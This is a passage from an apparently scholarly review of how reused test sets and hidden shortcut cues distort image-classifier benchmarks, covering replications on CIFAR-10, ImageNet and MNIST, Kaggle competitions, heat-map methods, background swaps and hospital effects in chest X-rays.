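The first of the contestant's 1,000 random guessers would set the leaderboard score at 50%. A later guesser would have to score about four and a half standard deviations above its expected accuracy to beat that by a full percentage point. The leaderboard would almost certainly keep showing 50%, so the contestant could not find out which guessers to reverse.

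The guarantee comes from counting possible histories, as before. The published error can fall at most 1/η times, so a complete history consists of a short list of when it fell and to what value. The logarithm of the number of histories is then roughly (1/η) · ln(k/η), where unrestricted scores gave k · ln(n + 1). The resulting bound is of order

√( ln(k/η) / (ηn) )

A smaller step makes the published figures more precise but allows more histories. Setting η equal to the bound balances the two effects and leaves an error of order 1/n^(1/3), where k again appears only inside a logarithm. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to 1/n^0.4 with a randomised version. For 50,000 pictures, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls from 2.7 to 1.3 percentage points. He also showed that any further improvement would solve a harder problem in adaptive analysis on which researchers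 had made no progress for years.

The Ladder can miss real improvements on mature test sets, where they are small. In 2018, the five best of a group of published CIFAR-10 classifiers had accuracies between 96.9% and 97.1%. A Ladder with a step of one percentage point would have credited only the first of those five to be submitted.

Dwork, Blum and their colleagues showed what could happen to a reused test set, but they did not show whether it had happened to the popular ones. At the time, Google called unreliable leaderboards "a widely observed phenomenon in machine learning competitions", but nobody had measured the damage on a large scale.

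### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The direct way to measure whether a test set has worn out is to test old classifiers on new pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by repeating the steps that had produced the original test set. CIFAR-10's makers had taken its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures found by typing nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word and listed the 25 most common words for each label. This mattered because the mix of words was odd, with the stealth bomber as the most common kind of aeroplane in CIFAR-10.

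One researcher then picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused pictures, following the instructions given to the students who had labelled CIFAR-10. A second researcher removed doubtful ones. They discarded any that nearly duplicated a CIFAR-10 picture, then drew about 2,000 with the same mix of search words as CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete.

In 2019 Recht and colleagues extended the study to ImageNet with 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A few of the results, from the newest methods to methods older than modern neural networks:

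| Collection | Classifier | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let r be a classifier's error on the old test set and R its error on the population behind that set, and let r′ and R′ be the same quantities for the new set. Then

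r − r′ = (r − R) + (R − R′) + (R′ − r′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reusing the test set has inflated the old score. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new pictures are drawn from a harder population. The last is sampling error. For 10,000 pictures, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence and two at 99.99%, far too little to explain a drop of 11 points.

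A single classifier's scores cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but a sequence of classifiers can. Later classifiers are the product of more rounds of tuning on the old test set. If that tuning had produced much of their advantage, they would have lost most of it on the new pictures, and the ranking would have changed. In fact the order hardly moved, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The fitted lines were

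new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7% (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2% (ImageNet)

The slope of 1.69 makes progress look better than it was, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Error rates grew by a larger factor for the best CIFAR-10 classifiers than for the weak ones. In the 2018 study, some of the best made three times as many errors on the new pictures, while older networks made 1.7 to 2.3 times as many.

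Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which both patterns come from harder pictures alone. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty through Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

A harder test set raises μ and lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing their order. On the model's scale, ResNet-110's fall from 93.5% to 85.2% is a shift of 0.47. The same shift would take the best CIFAR-10 classifier from 98.4% to 95.3% and the random features from 85.6% to 72.4%, both within a point of the measured results in the table. The most heavily tuned classifier therefore lost no more than the others after adjusting for the difficulty of the pictures.

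This evidence cannot rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ruling it out would require a new test set drawn at random from the same pool as the old one. They did rule out some other explanations. Retuning the training settings recovered only about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. The duplicates that Barz and Denzler found in the old CIFAR-10 test set account for about 0.4 points.

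### Bias in the ImageNet replication

The new ImageNet pictures were harder partly because of how people had chosen them. Following the original procedure, Recht and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a grid of 48 pictures for each category and asked them to select the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The researchers built three test sets from the same candidates:

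| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every picture at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected pictures per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled pictures from one source, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The accuracies of all the networks in the study newer than AlexNet, which dates from 2012, span about the same range. The reported drop of 11 to 14 points comes from the matched set, which should have been the fairest comparison. Its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original pictures' 0.71.

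In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained why the matching failed. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would select a picture, so a picture can score high by luck. Such lucky pictures are more common in a pool with many doubtful candidates, such as unfiltered Flickr results, than in an already cleaned collection.

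Suppose 90% of people would select a clear picture and 50% would select a doubtful one. The cleaned collection is 80% clear and the raw pool 40% clear. Among pictures that exactly eight of ten workers select, about 95% of those from the cleaned collection are clear, but only 75% of those from the pool. Both groups have an observed selection frequency of 80%, but the true average is 88% for the pictures from the cleaned collection and 80% for those from the pool. A test set drawn from the pool to match the cleaned collection's observed frequencies is therefore harder.

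After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. That remainder includes any adaptive overfitting on ImageNet and the effects of every other difference between the two sets. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where two of the researchers had chosen the pictures themselves. In a check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old pictures and on the new ones that were hardest for the networks.

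### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, allowed something closer to the ideal experiment. Its makers had prepared 60,000 test digits in the early 1990s but released only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow. The other 50,000 disappeared, so nobody could have tuned a classifier to them. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the missing digits by working out how the makers had processed the original scans. The published description was vague about cropping and resizing, so they adjusted their procedure until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel, then applied it to the scans behind the missing test digits.

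| Classifier | Error on the 10,000 old digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best public entry tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Errors rose by between 0.08 and 0.41 points, and the classifiers ranked in almost the same order. After the test set had been used for 25 years, the published error rates were somewhat too low but still a good basis for choosing a classifier.

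Even this small rise may not come entirely from reuse, because the released digits were not a random sample of the full test set. Yadav and Bottou found that about half of the released digits came from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose writing was unusually clean. The recovered digits come from a different mix of writers and may be a little harder to classify.

Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings should last longer than error rates. When two classifiers face the same pictures, those that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the comparison. Let n₁₂ be the number of pictures that only the first classifier gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong. The first is worse, at 95% confidence, if

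n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 · √( n₁₂ + n₂₁ )

In their example, the first classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 pictures and the second makes 170, with n₁₂ = 40 and n₂₁ = 10. The difference of 30 is far above the required 12 and would still be significant if it were one of 4,545 comparisons planned in advance. Estimates of the individual error rates become imprecise after far fewer experiments. After 50, the 95% interval around the first classifier's 2% extends 0.5 points on either side, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

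### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gave researchers many more test sets to examine. It normally splits each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. They see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. Because both parts come from the same pool, there is no distribution gap, and the difference between the two scores directly estimates the adaptivity gap. The replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could not rule out a distribution gap in this way.

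In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, average public and private accuracy were within two points of each other, and the difference was negative about as often as positive, as chance would produce. Five competitions had larger differences. One had not split its data at random, three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

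The best public scores are the most likely to be inflated by luck, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions separately. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the public scores in this group were about one point too high. In a competition to classify product photographs, with 5,859 submissions and 530,455 public test pictures, public and private scores matched closely even in the top tenth.

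The researchers found more evidence of overfitting with a stricter test, in which they calculated how often a random division of each submission's errors would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In several competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, and they were most common among the top submissions. Some of the excess arises because the calculation treats submissions as independent, although many contestants use the same software. Some of it is probably real adaptive overfitting, but too small to matter for most purposes. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items as protection, and conclude that a difference between the test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reuse. The study is weaker evidence about very long use, because a Kaggle competition is much shorter than the decade that researchers spent on CIFAR-10.

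### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between classifiers limits overfitting to a reused test set. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same picture. On average, this was true of 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A test set that happens to favour one classifier will also favour a similar one, so testing the second adds little chance of another lucky score.

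Mania and colleagues also calculated how many classifiers with 75.6% accuracy a team could test on 50,000 pictures while keeping every score within one percentage point of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 550. An exact calculation using the known accuracy gives 257,397, and accounting for the classifiers' similarity gives about four times as many. If some pictures are easy for every classifier and mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to 100 million. ImageNet classifiers do not meet that assumption exactly, since their mistakes on hard pictures also coincide. All of these figures apply to classifiers fixed in advance. For classifiers chosen adaptively, Mania and colleagues proved that similarity can help, but only if the whole tree of classifiers a team might have built is similar enough, and nobody can inspect that tree. As indirect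 evidence, they ran an automatic search for good network designs on CIFAR-10. The 20 highest-rated designs agreed on 97.6% of pictures, whereas they would have agreed on about 94% if their mistakes were independent.

Researchers' habits may also have helped. They tend to follow up only on results that beat the previous best, which resembles the Ladder, though nobody enforces it. Recht and colleagues add that developers consider only networks that fit a fixed training set well, a far narrower choice than the theory allows for. Other theorists have pointed out that a larger number of possible labels makes a test set harder to exploit, or that people make little use of old results. The replications do not show which explanation matters most, and Mania and colleagues expect several to work together.

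None of these explanations means that a test set is safe from someone who deliberately exploits it, as the contestant with the random guessers did. They also offer little reassurance about test sets of a few hundred pictures, where choosing among the candidates in a single study can already distort the result.

### Rankings and accuracy figures

In his 2025 essay, Hardt concludes from these studies that rankings of classifiers carry over to new test sets but accuracy figures do not, so he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". His most demanding example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that researchers designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible while matching its size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt limits his claim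 to that era, partly because a model trained on much of the web may have had the test items in its training data.

An alternative to a fixed test set is to keep adding pictures that current models get wrong. Hardt's group has studied this too, and *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such a test can stall after a few rounds.

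Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the evidence on rankings but ask what a score measures. They use the idea of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test supports the conclusions people draw from it. Even an unused ImageNet test set would measure only how often a classifier reproduces ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. Each picture has one official label, although about a fifth of the pictures could reasonably have several.

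The usual scoring rule adds to the difficulty because it accepts any answer that has the official label among the classifier's five guesses. For a picture of a dog in a street labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct, while five sensible guesses that included two other kinds of schnauzer but not the official one would count as wrong. When experts gave the pictures all the labels that fitted, the ranking of classifiers stayed the same, but the gains from one to the next shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a higher rank on ImageNet is reasonable evidence of progress in classifying images, but that the score does not estimate accuracy on image classification in general.

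A hospital or company that wants to know how many mistakes to expect needs more than a ranking. The ranking can also mislead if classifiers rely on cues that merely happen to go with the labels. The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures came from the same sources as the old ones, through almost the same steps, so a background that went with a label in the old test set probably goes with it in the new one. A classifier that relies on such a background, like the one in the cow-and-camel example, would keep its place in the ranking.

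## Altering pictures and inspecting models, from 2016

Testing a classifier on new pictures from the same source does not expose a shortcut, and developers often have no pictures from elsewhere. They can still compute which parts of a picture influenced the classifier's answer, or alter the pictures they have and see whether its answers change. Altering pictures gives stronger evidence because it breaks the link between cue and label that a random split preserves. But someone usually has to suspect a cue first, and the alteration itself can affect the answer.

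### Heat maps and the husky classifier

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for estimating these contributions. It hides random combinations of patches, records the classifier's score each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches were visible. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation. The user needs no access to the classifier's workings and does not have to suspect a particular cue beforehand.

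Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built the flawed wolf-and-husky classifier, which a later writer mistook for an accident, to test whether such explanations help people. They trained it on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

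They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students gave their opinion of the classifier before and after seeing the same pictures with heat maps. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

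The heat maps clearly helped, but the task was easy. Nearly half the students had already thought of the snow, and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it. All the students judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment did not measure how often heat maps make people distrust a good one.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, described a shortcut that nobody had planted. Using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, they compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small picture patches. Both recognised horses in the test pictures very well.

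The researchers made heat maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for the answer and passes it back through the classifier until it reaches the pixels. If a unit j has relevance Rⱼ and its input i contributed zᵢⱼ to it, then that input receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

For example, a unit with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second. The shares add up to the original score, so the map divides the whole score among the pixels. Bach, Montavon and colleagues had already extended the method to Fisher vectors in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) and used it to look for flaws in the same collection.

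The neural network's heat map marked the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, which the heat map had only suggested.

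Lapuschkin and colleagues call such a classifier a "Clever Hans". Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans was a horse who seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face, and could not answer when he couldn't see the face.

Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a method called SpRAy:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture with a given label.
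2. Shrink the maps to one small size.
3. Sort them into groups by similarity, using spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to see whether there are clearly separate groups, and show these to a person.

For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of heat maps, which marked a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, or hurdles and other riding surroundings. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its heat maps for all 20 labels. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network was using it as a cue. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's answers.

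SpRAy can be used without specifying a cue in advance, but a person still has to recognise that a group looks wrong. It works best for cues that stay in one place. The tags formed separate groups in portrait and landscape pictures, presumably because their positions differed, so a cue that could appear anywhere might not form a group.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures with one label. A classifier counted as having learned the cue if adding it to pictures the classifier had given other labels changed the answer to the linked label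 more than 85% of the time. Classifiers that responded to each cue less than 10% of the time served as normal ones for comparison.

The researchers tried four kinds of heat map and scored how similar each map was to an ideal one that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. On pictures with the tag, the maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for classifiers that used the tag, and between 0.41 and 0.81 for normal classifiers, which ignored it. A bright spot on a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the tag. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

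Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how willingly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of these people had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and not others. The median answers were:

| Help provided | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
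|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a classifier's answer depends on something the user defines with example pictures, such as stripes. People rejected the faulty classifier only if they had both these scores and a warning. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they caused some doubt but no clear rejection. The husky experiment had a more favourable result, but there the cue filled much of the picture and the classifier's mistakes revealed it.

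Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their own simple test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure where an ideal map scored 1. They proposed a test in which a second classifier replaces the human judge. For each of three cues, they trained 200 networks on simple pictures of shapes, 100 that used the cue and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on the heat maps from 70 networks of each kind, then had it sort the maps from the remaining 60 networks by kind.

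The second classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time for flat shapes and 99 to 100% for three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing. For the three-dimensional shapes, it succeeded even on pictures that did not contain the cue and had an unrelated label, although people could see nothing suspicious in the heat maps for those pictures. Heat maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people miss. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. A developer who does not know the shortcut cannot produce such examples, so the reply does not refute Adebayo and colleagues' practical conclusion.

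### Hiding or adding part of a picture

The simplest way to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue is to add that cue to pictures and see how its predictions change. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, did this with pictures of skin lesions from the public ISIC collection. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Inserting a patch into pictures of malignant lesions reduced the share that a network recognised from 57% to 37%.

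Hiding the object tests whether the rest of the picture is enough to predict the label. As with Shamir's background patches, a high score does not measure how much the classifier relies on the background when the object is visible.

The mask used to cover an object can also become a cue. Blacking out a bird along its outline leaves its shape visible. A black rectangle hides the outline but still shows the bird's size and proportions. And if a classifier has never seen a black rectangle in training, its answer may change because of the rectangle rather than because the bird is hidden.

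Vision transformers offer a way round this problem. These networks cut a picture into small squares, called tokens, and can process the list with some of them missing, so nobody has to paint anything over the gap. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, divided each ImageNet picture into 196 tokens and deleted one at a time. A token's influence is the amount by which the network's confidence in the correct label falls without it. They then computed

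M = (largest influence outside the object's box) / (largest influence inside it)

where the box is a rectangle that people had drawn around the object. A value above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside it.

Kang and colleagues compared three networks with the same design but different training. They used 38,775 pictures, after excluding those that the object nearly filled. M averaged 0.35 to 0.68 on pictures that all three networks classified correctly, and 0.83 to 0.94 on pictures that at least one got wrong. DINO, a forerunner of the DINOv2 network, had the lowest values. When they inspected pictures with a high M, they found watermarks, and people whose uniforms or helmets were associated with the label.

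The labels with the highest averages among correctly classified pictures included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", at 2.6 to 5.0. Kang and colleagues point out that such objects may be too small to recognise, so the networks use their surroundings. For a space bar, that means the rest of the keyboard, which is a reasonable clue. The formula also tends to produce higher values for small objects. If a ball covered five tokens and influence were spread at random, the most influential token would lie outside the box 97% of the time.

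Deleting one token at a time could also miss a cue that fills the background, since removing one square of grass has little effect while the others remain. The method doesn't require anyone to name a cue, but it needs a box for every picture. The researchers have not checked its scores against known shortcuts.

### Swapping backgrounds

Putting the object on a different background leaves it visible and tests which of the two the classifier follows. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of such pictures called ImageNet-9. They grouped part of ImageNet under nine broad labels, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", cut the objects out with a standard program, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50, depended on its training as follows:

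| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained only on the nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same label | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random label | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues made the same-label pictures by the same cutting and pasting as the random-background ones, but with a new background that still suits the label. The drop from the original pictures to these is 13.9 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 6.4 for the other, and comes mainly from the editing. The further drop to random backgrounds, which they call the background gap, measures the effect of a misleading background. It is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second, so the first depends less on backgrounds, even though the total drops are similar, at 19.9 and 20.7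 points. They could not explain why the wider training had reduced the gap.

The size of the effect depends on which backgrounds the tester picks. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's label. One background from an insect picture had this effect on 52% of the objects that were not insects. These figures describe the worst backgrounds in a large collection, so they are a poor guide to how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use.

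In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (November 2026) measured how much accuracy falls as the background becomes less suitable for the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, had a program fill the holes, and pasted in objects with 918 different labels. They ranked the backgrounds for each object by the similarity between the object's label and the background picture's original label, averaged over ten existing classifiers. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar backgrounds, and it fell for all 35 models tested.

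The pictures at both ends of this comparison are pasted, so the effect of pasting on accuracy largely cancels out. Accuracy still fell with distance after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position and for visible seams. The result depends on how similarity is measured, since distances taken from a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance.

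Tests of this kind don't require a list of cues, but they require the outline of every object and can reveal only reliance on the background. Developers can also repair a classifier by training it on pictures with swapped backgrounds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) needed only a few hundred pictures with the object marked by hand to do this.

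### Edited chest X-rays

Cutting and pasting does not work for something like fluid in the lungs, which has no clean outline. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a generative model, which produces pictures from written descriptions, to add a disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. Two radiology readers examined 800 edited X-rays and found 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases tried, the requested finding was visible in 89 to 99% of cases, and the researchers dropped the other two diseases.

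They then took X-rays of patients without any finding, edited them to add one disease at a time, and ran existing diagnostic models on the images before and after each edit. If the edit adds only the requested disease, any change in the score for another disease measures how much the model uses the added disease as a cue for the other. In every model tested, adding a disease changed the scores for others. Even in the model with the smallest effects, adding a lung mass raised the typical score for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

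But the edits often added more than the researchers had requested. When the researchers asked for fluid in the lung tissue, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the pictures, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those pictures would be right. For the other diseases, an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of pictures. This is less of a problem because the reported changes are medians, which a side effect in fewer than half of the pictures would not move much. An enlarged heart also can't easily explain why scores for a hernia changed when the researchers added fluid.

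Two of the models tended to report fluid in the lung tissue whatever disease the researchers had added. The models could be relying on a shortcut, or the editing program may leave traces that look like fluid. Passing X-rays through the program without adding a disease would help distinguish these explanations, much as the same-label backgrounds do in ImageNet-9.

RoentMod can test only the diseases that someone thinks of adding, and radiologists must check the edits. But it tests one suspected cue at a time on the same patient, which comparisons between different patients cannot do.

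### Searching a model's internal features

Researchers can also look for a cue in a network's internal features. Bersch and colleagues did this for one vision transformer by identifying which label each part of the picture supported. In some failures, many parts still supported the object's label, but the network's final answer was different. Using these parts to re-rank the possible answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they had studied. However, most of the drop in accuracy on unsuitable backgrounds came from pictures where few parts supported the object's label.

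*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 search methods in one toolkit. The methods test whether the features still reveal some other attribute, such as the patient's sex, among pictures with the same diagnosis. The user has to name the attribute and supply its value for every picture.

The methods often give different results. The researchers tried 12 of them on artificial features that contained no hidden attribute, and three gave a false alarm every time. Requiring a positive result from at least seven methods removed the false alarms. On a public collection of chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of 13 methods flagged the patient's sex, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable methods, the count fell to 3 to 5 out of 10, and on a second collection it was 2 or 3.

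Even full agreement would not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. A network's features can reveal a patient's sex even if the network doesn't use that information in its diagnosis. Researchers can test whether it does by switching off the relevant features and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

Le and colleagues tried this on the skin pictures. For each unit in the network's last layer before the answer, they computed what share of its heat map fell on the coloured patch, which required the exact outline of the patch in 50 pictures. Switching off the units with a share above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Many other units responded to both the patch and the lesion, so they could not remove the response to one without the other.

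Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) separated such mixtures more successfully in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active for any one picture. Each entry then tends to represent a single thing. They calculated how closely each entry followed the presence of a coloured bandage, set the 1% that followed it most closely to zero, and converted the list back into ordinary features for the unchanged final layer.

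In ResNet-50, accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage rose from 33.5% to 74.3%, so its original answers had depended heavily on those entries. In AlexNet, an older network, it rose only from 38.6% to 51.6%. Both results required just 50 pictures of benign lesions, sorted by whether they showed a bandage, but someone had to notice the bandages first.

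## Medical images and tests at other hospitals, from 2018

Researchers could deal with the bandages in the skin pictures only after someone had noticed them. External validation, another check used in medical research, does not depend on suspecting a cue. Researchers test a finished classifier on pictures from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Since 2018, such tests have revealed large drops in accuracy that ordinary held-out tests had missed. But an outside test cannot expose the many cues that hospitals share, and hospitals also differ in ways that lower a score even when the classifier uses no shortcut.

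### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a government research hospital, supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network of hospitals in Indiana 3,807. The researchers trained one network on the NIH pictures, one on the Mount Sinai pictures and one on both. They split the data by patient, holding out 20% of the patients for testing, and used the Indiana pictures only as an outside test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

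| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 comes from a properly held-out test set, and developers with data from both hospitals would have reported it. The same network scored 0.815 at Indiana. When Zech and colleagues set its threshold to catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set, it correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the joint set but only 23% at Indiana.

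The network trained on both hospitals scored higher on the joint test set than on either hospital's part of it, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai pictures had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH pictures. The AUC is the share of random pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the ill patient is ranked higher, with ties counting as half. About 92% of the ill patients in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the healthy ones did. So in about 74% of pairs (0.92 × 0.80), the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these right without using any information about the lungs. It gets about 2% of pairs wrong and ties on the other 24%, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.861.

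The same arithmetic accounts for the network's score. Suppose it ranked all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, and ranked the patients within each hospital as well as its separate scores indicate. Its AUC on the joint set would be

0.74 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.06 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93

where 0.18 and 0.06 are the shares of pairs from within Mount Sinai and within the NIH. This does not prove that the network ranked every pair this way, but the high score does not require it to read lungs any better than the single-hospital networks did.

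### How the hospital becomes a proxy for the disease

A network can come to use the hospital as a sign of disease without anyone telling it where a picture comes from:

1. The pictures reveal their origin. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH pictures, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai pictures and 95.6% of the Indiana pictures.
2. The disease is more common at one hospital than at another.
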